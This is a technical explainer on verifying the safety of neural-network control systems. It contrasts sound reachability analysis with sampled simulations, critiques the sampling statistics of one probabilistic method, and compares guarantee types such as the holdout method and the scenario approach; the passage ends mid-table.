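# Stating safety guarantees that combine sampled trajectories with sound reachability analysis

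## Closed loops, reachable sets and sampled trajectories

Safety verification of neural-network control systems means trying to establish, before a car, aircraft or robot goes into use, that the neural network steering it will not bring it into a dangerous state. The evidence comes mainly from reachability analysis and simulation. Reachability analysis computes with whole sets of states and bounds everything the system can do from any start in a given region, but on large systems it becomes imprecise or needs too much computation. Simulation follows single starting states forward, often chosen at random. It needs little computation even on large systems, but it covers only the starts that somebody tried. Many published methods combine the two, so a reader of the resulting guarantee has to work out which part holds for every state and which part holds for most states with some confidence.

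### The loop and its reachable sets

A control system consists of a plant, which is the physical system, and a controller that steers it. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) describes a repeating cycle in which the controller computes a control input from the plant's current state and the plant moves to a new state under that input. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the controller and the plant continually act on each other. When the controller is a neural network, a small deviation at one step changes the network's next input, so checking the network alone on a single pass from input to output does not establish how the loop behaves.

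The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead suddenly slows, and the problem is to determine whether the gap will stay above a prescribed safe distance for the next five seconds. The lead car may start anywhere between positions 90 and 110 and the following car anywhere between 10 and 11, with each car's speed also in a narrow range. These possibilities form the initial set, which contains infinitely many starting states, and the question applies to all of them.

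The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the loop can be in at that time, from any start in the initial set. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define it by a recursion. Write X₀ for the initial set and f for one turn of the loop:

R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ), meaning f applied to every state in Rₜ.

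The reachable tube contains the states reachable over a time interval. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from the reachable set at a single instant. The difference matters for a physical machine because a drone may be clear of a wall at every time step and still touch it between steps.

For most nonlinear plants with a network in the loop, nobody can compute these sets exactly. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation R̂ₜ, a set of some convenient shape, such as a box, that contains all of Rₜ and usually more. If R̂ₜ contains no unsafe state at any time up to the horizon, the system is safe over that period, because every state it can reach at time t lies in Rₜ and therefore in R̂ₜ. The argument does not depend on where the system starts, so the guarantee is worst-case. It covers every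 allowed initial state without exception and involves no probability.

If R̂ₜ overlaps the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory visits. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore uses a procedure that returns either "verified" or "inconclusive", and notes that an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe.

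A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is true for every state it covers, provided its stated premises hold. It is complete if it returns "safe" for every safe system. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, when the number of steps has no limit, no method that always halts can be both. They built a network that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. Their plant only passes the network's output back as the next state. Deciding whether this loop ever reaches a certain state therefore amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. Practical tools avoid this problem by fixing a finite horizon, but they can still fail because the analysis takes too much computation or loses too much precision.

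### Why the computed sets grow

Much of the lost precision comes from the convenient shapes used to enclose reachable sets. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through a classical example in which a square of width 0.1 rotates rigidly around the origin. Suppose a tool stores only upright boxes. After a turn of 45 degrees, it must enclose the tilted square in an upright one, which multiplies the width by √2. It then rotates the larger box and encloses that in turn. After eight such steps, the square is back where it began, still 0.1 wide, but the computed box has a width of 0.1·(√2)⁸ = 1.6.

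Specialists call this the wrapping effect. It can be worse than a factor of sixteen. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), for example, treats systems in which every trajectory converges to a single point but the interval computation diverges. Zhang and Yap reduced the effect by letting the internal representation turn with the square, which then took 85 small boxes to cover, both at the start and at every later snapshot.

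Approximating the network also adds error. A common technique replaces the network, over the current set of states, with a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the difference. Tian and colleagues tracked this error on a system with two state variables. Between the third and fourth steps, the network's error interval grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the interval for the plant's dynamics grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Most of the overestimate therefore came from approximating the network. The error compounds because a larger set of states forces the tool to approximate the network over a larger region, where the fit is poorer, and the poorer fit enlarges the next set.

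Everett and colleagues note that cruder methods lose further precision by computing the highest and lowest control the network could give anywhere in the set and applying both to every state, even though the network would give each state only one. Splitting the initial set into pieces and analyzing each separately tightens the bounds, but the computing time this takes rises steeply with the number of state variables.

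The 2026 competition shows where this leaves the field. Four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems, and no controller had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The three problems below all fall within those limits, and three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, gave these answers:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 seconds | verified, 14 minutes |
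| Quadrotor | verified, 33 seconds | verified, 58 minutes | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

The first two rows support the point about inconclusive answers. Simulations suggested the quadrotor was safe, but JuliaReach could not prove it, and two other tools then did. JuliaReach succeeded on an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. Nobody has settled the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues report that its simulations look stable while CORA's reachable set "explodes". They attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, since the plant and controller are both fairly simple. JuliaReach does prove the property when the range of starting velocities is halved.

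Networks in current robotics can be far larger than verification tools can handle. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, report that these tools can handle networks of up to a few hundred neurons, while the planners they study, which generate whole routes from images or language, often have millions of parameters. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, computed sound over-approximations for systems with up to 72 state dimensions, compared with a maximum of 12 in the competition. They warn, however, that error can still accumulate when a tool propagates sets over a long horizon.

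### What simulations show by themselves

Simulation avoids all of this because an engineer only has to run the loop, and a network with a billion parameters can in principle be run as easily as one with a hundred. Nath and colleagues note that statistical methods scale better but give weaker guarantees.

Simulation can, however, disprove a worst-case claim. The claim covers every start, so one start that leads to an unsafe state refutes it. CROWN-Reach refuted the "more robust" double pendulum controller with a single run from the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3. Because a simulator rounds numbers and advances time in small steps, a run that barely enters the unsafe region might be a numerical artifact. CORA's developers guard against this by simulating first and, when a run appears to violate the specification, recomputing that run with sound set arithmetic.

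Such a run refutes the safety of the model, and the result can depend on the model's details. In the competition's single pendulum problem, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools verified that version. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only a network that responds continuously, and with continuous control a simulation from a corner of the initial set misses the required range. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps, list the specification as not holding. These results are compatible because they concern three different loops. Proofs of safety also depend on the model, so a sound verdict applies to the physical machine only to the extent that the model's equations, disturbance limits and timing match it.

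Safe trajectories prove much less. Each one establishes safety only for its own start, so a thousand of them establish it for a thousand starts out of infinitely many. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software at a 1969 conference when he said that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence (NATO Science Committee, *Software Engineering Techniques*, 1970). We can draw conclusions from safe runs about untested starts only if we assume something about how the tested ones were chosen. The runs can then support a statement about how rare unsafe starts are and how confident we can be in it.

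### A one-line system

A very small example is enough to show the difficulty. Let the state be a single number x that evolves by

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + e(x(t)),

with starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. The term e is a learned component. An engineer can query it, feeding in a value of x and reading off e(x), but has no usable formula for it. The system is safe if x never leaves [−1, 1].

Suppose that |e(x)| is at most 0.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. Then the system is safe, and the proof takes two lines:

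1. If |x(t)| ≤ 1, then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(t)| + |e(x(t))| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
2. Every start satisfies |x(0)| ≤ 1, so by induction |x(t)| ≤ 1 at every later step.

This is the same kind of sound reasoning that the large tools perform. It covers every starting point, and here it also covers an unlimited number of steps, because the interval [−1, 1] maps into itself. The undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for all loops, but it still allows an easy proof for this one.

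The condition on e is sufficient but not necessary. If e(x) = −0.8·x, then |e(x)| reaches 0.8 at the ends of the interval, which breaks the bound. But the loop becomes x(t+1) = −0.3·x(t), so the state shrinks toward zero from every start. A verifier relying on the two-line argument would have to return "inconclusive" for this safe system.

The example also shows the loss of precision. If we know only that |e| ≤ 0.4 on the whole interval, the over-approximations are [−0.9, 0.9] after one step and [−0.85, 0.85] after two, and they approach [−0.8, 0.8] as the steps continue. If e(x) is in fact −0.4·x, the true reachable sets after one and two steps are [−0.1, 0.1] and [−0.01, 0.01]. The over-approximations are wider because the bound allows e to push outward at every state, while this e always pushes inward.

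Now suppose that nobody has proved a bound on e. Instead, the engineer has queried e at 300 points drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1], and |e| was at most 0.4 at each of them. The proof needs |e| to be at most 0.5 everywhere on the interval, and e could still exceed that in a narrow spike. For example, suppose |e| is at most 0.4 except between 0.899 and 0.901, where e rises to 0.8 at x = 0.9. A trajectory starting at 0.9 then moves to 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25, outside the safe interval. The spike occupies a thousandth of the interval, so all 300 queries would miss it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, about 74 percent.

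A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For e, it is a number L such that |e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the interval. The spike climbs by at least 0.4 over a distance of 0.001, so any Lipschitz constant for this e is at least 400. The 300 answers don't rule out such a value.

The engineer has a valid proof whose premise covers every point of the interval, but evidence about only 300 of those points. What can the engineer claim about the system?

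## Whether samples only speed up a proof or serve as its premises

Samples such as the 300 queries may only help an engineer find a proof that would be equally good without them, or the conclusion may hold only if they represent the cases that nobody tried. The test is whether the procedure could return "safe" for an unsafe system if the samples were replaced with arbitrary or adversarial data and nothing else changed. If it could not, the samples are search-only and the claim is still a worst-case claim. If it could, they are premise samples, and the claim can be no stronger than the statistics behind them.

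The queries are premises of the two-line argument, because a bad choice of query points can make its conclusion false. In the one-line system with the spike, an adversary could query e at 300 points between 0 and 0.1. Every answer would be at most 0.4, and the argument would return "safe" even though the trajectory starting at 0.9 leaves the interval.

Now suppose the engineer obtains a formula for e. The engineer uses the same 300 answers only to guess that |e| never exceeds 0.4, then gives the formula to a solver that either proves this bound for every x in [−1, 1] or finds an x that violates it. For the spiked e, the solver would find a point near 0.9 no matter where the adversary had looked.

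The test applies only to "safe" verdicts, since an unsafe run refutes safety no matter who chose its start.

### Samples that guide the search

Because splitting the initial set finely everywhere takes too long, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) uses simulations to decide where splitting is worthwhile. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) applies the idea to a closed loop, in these steps:

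1. Draw starts at random from the initial set, run the loop from each, and record the smallest and largest values at every time step.
2. Compute a sound over-approximation for the whole initial set.
3. If it lies inside the simulated range at every step, keep it. Otherwise split the set and treat each piece in the same way.
4. Stop when no pieces are left or the time is up, and return the over-approximations of all pieces, including the unfinished ones.

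Step 3 saves time because the true reachable set is at least as wide as the simulated range. Once a piece's over-approximation fits inside that range, splitting the piece further cannot narrow the overall result.

The one-line system shows the effect of bad simulations. Let e(x) = −0.4·x again, and suppose a tool bounds 0.5·x and −0.4·x separately and adds the bounds. Over the whole interval, this gives the same loose bound as before, [−0.9, 0.9]. If the tool cuts the interval into pieces of width w, the combined bound shrinks to ±(0.1 + 0.4·w), which is ±0.2 for pieces of width 0.25. Correct simulations fall within ±0.1. The bound for the piece [0, 0.125] is [−0.05, 0.0625], which is already within that range, so the tool stops cutting that piece and refines the ends of the interval instead.

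An adversary could report that every simulation ended at zero. No piece would then fit, so the tool would keep splitting everywhere until it ran out of time. The adversary could also report simulations as far out as ±0.9, and the tool would accept the first bound and stop. That bound is true but loose, so the verdict would be "inconclusive" if the unsafe states began at 0.6. Neither false report can produce a false "safe", because the pieces cover the initial set and every piece has a sound bound.

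Other methods guess a statement from samples and then prove it. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes such methods by Paulsen and Wang (2022) and by Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023). Some networks contain smooth curved functions that a verifier has to enclose between straight lines. These methods evaluate the curve at sample points and fit candidate lines to the results. They then use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether the curve crosses a line anywhere. If bad samples led to a line that the curve crosses, the solver rejects it and the method has to guess again.

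The guess can also be a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cersyve test problems, which cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a trained network acts as a safety certificate by marking out a set of states. The verifier must show that every state in the set meets the safety constraint and that the controlled system never leaves the set. This set plays the same part as the interval [−1, 1] in the two-line proof. The network can be trained on any data, because a badly trained certificate fails the check.

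The check has to cover every point. If the engineer tested the guessed bound on 10,000 fresh samples instead of proving it, those samples would be premises.

Many verifiers also start with an attack, a quick search for an input that breaks the property. Marzari and colleagues note that a failed attack is only a heuristic indication of robustness, so the proof still has to cover every input.

### PT-LiRPA puts samples inside the proof

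Marzari and colleagues' paper mainly presents PT-LiRPA, a method that uses samples as premises. It verifies a neural network alone, without a plant. Typically, this means checking whether an image classifier's output label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to some amount r. Bounds on a network's output also matter for control. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* bounds its controller's output with CROWN, one of the sound methods that PT-LiRPA modifies.

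In the common ReLU design, each neuron computes a weighted sum z and passes on max(0, z). CROWN and its relatives enclose this bent function between straight lines. To choose the lines, they need an interval [l, u] that contains z for every allowed input. When l is negative and u is positive, the upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for all z between l and u.

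Sound methods compute l and u from the intervals of the previous layer, and the result is often too wide. PT-LiRPA instead runs random inputs through the network and takes the smallest and largest z it observes. This gives a tighter interval, but it may leave out values that z can take. Suppose z ranges from −5 to 7, but the samples only span −5 to 3. At z = 7 the line reaches only 3·12/8 = 4.5 while the neuron outputs 7, so the line is not an upper bound for that input.

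On a toy network with two inputs, the exact output range was −33 to 18.9, and CROWN gave −42 to 24.3. With intervals from 10,000 samples, PT-LiRPA gave −34.4 to 24.2, which removed most of CROWN's error at the lower end.

The replacement test shows that these samples serve as premises. If the method is given 10,000 copies of the original image, every interval shrinks to a single number, every neuron looks linear, and the method may call a fragile network robust. Marzari and colleagues accept this and present their guarantee as a probabilistic complement to formal proofs.

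They take the number of samples from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Let R be the fraction of the input region for which the sampled interval should be correct, so that 1 − R is the violation probability, the chance that a fresh random input falls outside. Let ψ be the confidence, the share of repeated samplings in which the interval achieves this. They state that n samples give ψ = 1 − Rⁿ, so an engineer needs

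n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R).

For R = ψ = 0.99, this is 459 samples for one neuron.

A network has many neurons, and the final bound relies on all of their intervals. With m neurons, Marzari and colleagues allow each interval to miss only a fraction (1 − R)/m of the inputs and require confidence ψ^(1/m) for each. The number of samples per neuron becomes

n′ ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

For 1,000 neurons and the same R and ψ, n′ is about 1.15 million. The proof uses a separate sample of that size for each neuron, or about 1.15 billion points in total. The result is a linear lower bound on the network's output that holds, with 99 percent confidence, for at least 99 percent of the input region.

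### One end or two

There is a mistake in the first step. The expression 1 − Rⁿ is correct for a bound on one side. The largest of n observations leaves more than a fraction 1 − R above it only if all n observations miss that top fraction, which happens with probability Rⁿ. PT-LiRPA uses both the smallest and the largest observation, so it can miss inputs at both ends. If 0.6 percent of values lie below the interval and 0.6 percent above it, each end passes a 1 percent test but the interval as a whole fails. For values with a continuous distribution, the confidence for the whole interval is

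1 − n·Rⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)·Rⁿ.

At n = 459 and R = 0.99, this is about 0.94 instead of 0.99. The journal version of the paper and the earlier preprint both have 1 − Rⁿ, and neither contains the corrected figures in this table:

| Coverage 0.99 for | Samples per neuron by the paper's formula | Confidence stated | Confidence with both ends counted | Samples per neuron for 0.99 with both ends counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
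| one neuron | 459 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 662 |
| 1,000 neurons | 1.15 million | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.42 million |

The mistake grows with the number of neurons, but drawing about a quarter more samples per neuron in the second case is enough to reach the confidence that the paper states.

### What the method achieved

Marzari and colleagues compared certified radii, the largest pixel change r at which a method still returns "robust", on ten images for each of seven networks. Their method's radii were up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN's. Compared with two earlier probabilistic methods, they were up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times as large as those of randomized smoothing.

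These are the best cases. On one network, PT-LiRPA improved on PROVEN by only 0.4 percent. On another, randomized smoothing certified a larger radius than PT-LiRPA, about 0.0063 compared with 0.0047. The comparison with smoothing is also loose, because smoothing certifies a modified classifier that averages over random noise.

Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading sound verifier, and tested the combination on problems from earlier VNN-COMP competitions. On two sets of image problems, α,β-CROWN alone left 8 of 96 properties undecided. With PT-LiRPA it returned "robust" for all eight, and the total time for the two sets fell from about 50 minutes to 14. No sound proof supports those eight verdicts, so their reliability depends entirely on how accurate the sampled intervals are.

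### From most inputs to every input

In their introduction, Marzari and colleagues claim "verification soundness for any input in the perturbation region" at a specified confidence. But the lemmas based on Wilks cover only a fraction R of the inputs, and the authors call that guarantee weak.

The sampled interval can be much narrower than the true range. Take a neuron that adds up the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, each of which may change by up to r. If every pixel changes by r in the same direction, the sum moves by 784r. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 16r, and the most extreme of 350,000 random draws lies about 75r from the center. The sampled interval therefore contains the neuron's value for almost every random input, but it spans only about a tenth of the true range, and an attacker could choose an input whose value falls outside it.

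To extend the guarantee to every input, Marzari and colleagues try two approaches. One assumes a Lipschitz constant, and they concede that the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. The other, which their algorithm uses, comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest observations. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two smallest values in the sample. The method moves the lower end of the interval from Y₁ down to

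Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

and moves the upper end outward in the same way. Here p is the accepted chance of failure at one end. The number a describes how quickly values thin out near the minimum, and the method estimates it from the sample. There are 2m ends in a network of m neurons, so adding up the chances of failure gives a confidence of at least 1 − 2mp that every interval contains every possible value.

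This would be a uniform guarantee if it worked as stated, but the theory describes the limit as the number of samples grows to infinity, and it applies only if the values near the minimum follow a certain kind of distribution. It gives no error bound for 350,000 samples, the number used in the main experiments. In the 784-pixel example, that many samples fall far short of the extreme, 784r. With p = 0.01, the average correction in the paper's tests was about 8 percent, which would move the end of the interval only from 75r to about 81r.

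The exponent in the formula also appears to be inverted. Suppose the share of inputs with values within a distance x of the true minimum shrinks like xᵃ. Then the ratio of Y₁'s distance from the minimum to Y₂'s distance, raised to the power a, is approximately uniform between 0 and 1. Solving for Y₁'s distance gives (1 − p)^(−1/a) where the paper has (1 − p)^(−a). With the paper's exponent, the corrected end reaches the true minimum with probability (1 − p)^(a²), which is about 0.96 instead of 0.99 for p = 0.01 and a = 2. A neuron that adds two inputs, like those in the first layer of the toy network, typically has a = 2. One of those neurons can reach 7, but its corrected interval ends at 6.99, although a single miss could be bad luck because even a correct 99 percent method sometimes fails.

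The confidence reported in the paper is harder to explain. For the comparison of radii, the paper reports setting 1 − 2mp to at least 0.99, which for 1,000 neurons requires p to be at most 0.000005. Yet in a separate test on one of the same networks, its bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN, a newer sound method, once p fell below 0.005. The correction at p = 0.000005 is at least 2,000 times as large as at p = 0.01, so the intervals should be far too wide to improve on a sound method. Another experiment uses p = 0.01, which the paper describes as giving at least 99 percent confidence in the final results. For 1,000 neurons, 1 − 2mp is then −19, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

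The algorithm also divides difficult regions into smaller ones and draws new samples in each, but the final confidence of 1 − 2mp counts the chances of failure only once. If each round of sampling may fail with probability 0.01, the chances over 100 rounds add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

The method may still be accurate in practice. The sampled intervals only determine the slopes of the lines, and the last step takes the minimum over the whole input region, corners included, so an interval that is too short does not necessarily make the final bound false. For one network, Marzari and colleagues could compute the true ranges of all ten outputs with an exact solver, and PT-LiRPA's bounds contained every one. This is evidence that the bounds are often right, but it does not establish 99 percent confidence for every input, so the eight extra "robust" verdicts are best treated as well-informed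 estimates.

### Premises hidden in the sound part

A proof that uses no samples as premises can still depend on assumptions that people have checked in only a finite number of cases, such as the accuracy of the plant model. Engineers often set the model's disturbance limits by reachset conformance, in which they record runs of the physical machine and widen the limits until the model's reachable sets contain every measurement. The recordings cover only what the machine did during the tests, and the machine may later do something that the reachable sets leave out.

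The replacement test gives different answers for claims about a model and claims about the real system. Suppose a team sets a drone's disturbance limits from recordings made only on calm days. The limits will be too small, but a verifier may still prove that the modeled drone never touches a wall. That result is true of the model whatever the recordings were, but it may be false of the real drone on a windy day. The recordings are therefore premise samples only for the claim about the real drone. A guarantee worded only as "the system is safe" could mean either claim.

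Computer arithmetic is another hidden premise. Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing sound verifiers bound the wrong model, because they analyze the full-precision network while the deployed one runs in rounded arithmetic.

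Floating-point errors can make an actual verifier's verdict false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also built networks that make a second type of verifier return wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations.

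Rounding affects refutations too. In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, and the organizers run the network on that input. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted inputs that fell outside the specification by a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false and two contradictory answers might both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output showed a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organizers did not count the result against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so it cannot settle every borderline case.

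The verifier's own code can also be wrong, which is hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute a claimed proof. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every problem in one set, but the results later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 hidden counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Any tool that returns "verified" on one of these problems must contain an error.

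The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. On three groups of ten problems, Marabou wrongly reported 29 of the 30 false properties as verified. Its developers suspected its interaction with an outside optimization program, but Zhou and colleagues report that the specific cause remains unknown.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a software package that the tools used to compute bounds. The package handled average-pooling layers incorrectly. Such a layer slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The package's calculation treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different distance. The package's developers have since fixed this. Because the two tools shared the package, their agreement on a verdict was weaker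 evidence than it looked.

Errors of this kind still occur. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one such result, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, had 955. These counts include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples, so they do not measure how often a "safe" verdict is wrong. They also cannot be used to calculate a violation probability for a new problem, because the competition problems are not a random sample of those engineers will face.

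Random samples can help find such bugs. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its own computed bounds. One result outside a supposedly sound bound proves that the code is wrong, but no number of results inside the bounds can prove that it is correct.

A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require a proof with every "safe" verdict. A separate and much simpler program could then check each proof. If the checker were correct, a bug in the verifier could waste time or lose a verdict, but it could not get a false "safe" verdict accepted. The verifier's code, like the samples used only for search, would then help to find a proof without being one of its premises.

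## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

When a safety argument uses samples as premises, as it does with the 300 queries of e, its conclusion must include a probability. Researchers attach that probability in several ways, and the resulting guarantees differ greatly in strength, even though an abstract might describe any of them as "safe with 95 percent confidence".

### Four statements

Let D be the sampled data, and let x be a fresh start drawn from a distribution P over the initial set. Let U be the set of starts for which the safety claim fails. U can depend on D, because the data often shapes the claim itself, for instance by fixing the bound that the system has to respect. Write Pr_D for the probability over repeated collections of the data, and Pr_{D,x} for the probability over the data and the fresh start together. The four common guarantees are then:

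1. Every start is safe: U = ∅.
2. With confidence 1 − β, every start is safe: Pr_D(U = ∅) ≥ 1 − β.
3. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of starts is unsafe: Pr_D(P(U) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β.
4. Averaged over the data and one fresh start, safety has probability at least 1 − α: Pr_{D,x}(x ∉ U) ≥ 1 − α.

Statement 1 is a worst-case claim. Statement 2 is a uniform guarantee because it covers all starts, but unlucky data can make it false. Statement 3 has two probabilities, one for unlucky data and one for unlucky starts. Statement 4 combines these into a single probability and covers only one newly drawn start.

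Each statement implies the ones below it. If U is always empty, it is empty at any confidence level, so statement 1 gives statement 2. If U is empty, then P(U) = 0, so statement 2 gives statement 3 for every ε and every distribution P. Statement 3 gives statement 4 because data collection yields P(U) > ε with probability at most β, and otherwise a fresh start fails with probability at most ε. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most ε + β, which serves as α.

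The implications do not hold in reverse. The spiked e breaks the bound of 0.4 on a thousandth of the interval, so some states break the bound even though at most 1 percent do. Statement 4 implies only a weak form of statement 3. If P(U) averages at most α over data collections, it exceeds ε in at most a fraction α/ε of them. An average failure rate of 5 percent therefore gives only 50 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of starts are unsafe.

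Statement 2 is rarer in the literature because it requires some knowledge of the system beyond the samples, such as a Lipschitz constant. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) aims for a guarantee of this type. It uses samples to compute a barrier certificate, a function that is low on the initial set, high on the unsafe set, and rises at most slowly on average as the system moves. The certificate's conditions must hold at every state, and the paper proves that they do with confidence 1 − β. Methods that use samples alone usually establish only statement 3 or 4.

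### Testing on fresh samples

Suppose |e| exceeds 0.4 on at least 1 percent of the interval [−1, 1]. Then |e| is at most 0.4 at a uniformly drawn query with probability at most 0.99, and at all 300 queries with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.049. The engineer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that |e| exceeds 0.4 on fewer than 1 percent of the states. This is statement 3 with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. It does not yet bound the fraction of unsafe starts, because it concerns uniformly drawn states and a running loop may visit some states far more often than others.

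If the engineer had chosen the value 0.4 before seeing any answers, this would be the simplest case of the holdout method. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend that method for estimating reachable sets. It has four steps:

1. Build an estimate of the reachable set from some training trajectories, in any way at all.
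2. Freeze the estimate and draw M fresh trajectories from the same distribution.
3. Count the number k that fall outside the estimate.
4. Find the largest violation probability v that is still compatible with so few failures, and report it as ε.

The last step goes by the name of binomial tail inversion. If the true violation probability is v, the chance of k or fewer failures in M trials is

Bin(k, M, v) = Σ (M choose j)·vʲ·(1 − v)^(M−j), summed over j from 0 to k.

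This chance shrinks as v grows, and ε is the largest v for which it is still at least β. If the true rate were above ε, the probability of a count as low as k would be below β, so ε falls below the true rate in at most a fraction β of repetitions. With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^M = β, the equation used for the 300 queries. With one failure among the 300, ε rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent at the same confidence.

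The argument holds however the team built the estimate, even with a neural network or a guess, as long as the team freezes the estimate in step 2. If the team adjusts it after looking at the test failures, the test data becomes training data.

### The scenario approach

An engineer who picks 0.4 as the bound because it was the largest of the 300 sampled values of |e(xᵢ)| has used the same data to choose the bound and to judge it. The scenario approach, which allows this, treats the choice as an optimization problem with one constraint per sample. Here the problem is to find the smallest c such that |e(xᵢ)| ≤ c for every sampled xᵢ, and the solution is the largest sampled value.

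In a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d of the samples hold the solution in place, and deleting any other sample leaves it unchanged. All the remaining samples satisfy the solution without having shaped it, so they work rather like a test set. Campi and Garatti turned this into an exact bound in 2008. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, restate it in a form that amounts, for N samples, to

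Pr_D(P(U) > ε) ≤ Bin(d − 1, N, ε).

For the largest of 300 answers, d = 1 and the right-hand side is again 0.99³⁰⁰ at ε = 0.01. So the engineer gets the same 95 percent confidence whether 0.4 was chosen before seeing the data or calculated from it.

Fitting more parameters to the same samples lowers the confidence. If the engineer fits separate upper and lower limits to e, then d = 2, and 300 samples support the 1 percent claim with only 80 percent confidence. Confidence drops in the same way for PT-LiRPA's two-ended intervals.

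*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) implements the one-variable version as a software tool. It measures how far each sampled network output lies outside a target set, or how deep inside it, and then moves the boundary of the set to the most extreme sample. For a 99.9 percent success rate with 99.9 percent confidence, it uses a simplified formula that requires 12,510 samples, though the exact bound above needs only 6,905. It also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which needs 3.8 million samples to estimate the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.001. This is much more information than a user who wants only one limit needs. The guarantee is also weaker, because an estimated success rate of 99.9 percent with an error of up to 0.1 percentage points guarantees only 99.8 percent.

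Fitting a reachable set is often not a convex problem, and the number of samples that determine the solution is then not known in advance. The "wait-and-judge" version of the scenario approach solves the problem first, then counts those samples by removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again. It computes ε from the count.

Dietrich and colleagues compared this with the holdout method on the Duffing oscillator, a system that has two state variables and can behave chaotically. They drew initial states uniformly from a small square, simulated each to time 100, and enclosed the end states in a region built from two bell-shaped functions. Both methods used 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹. Their second test used a quadrotor model with six state variables.

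| System | Method | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
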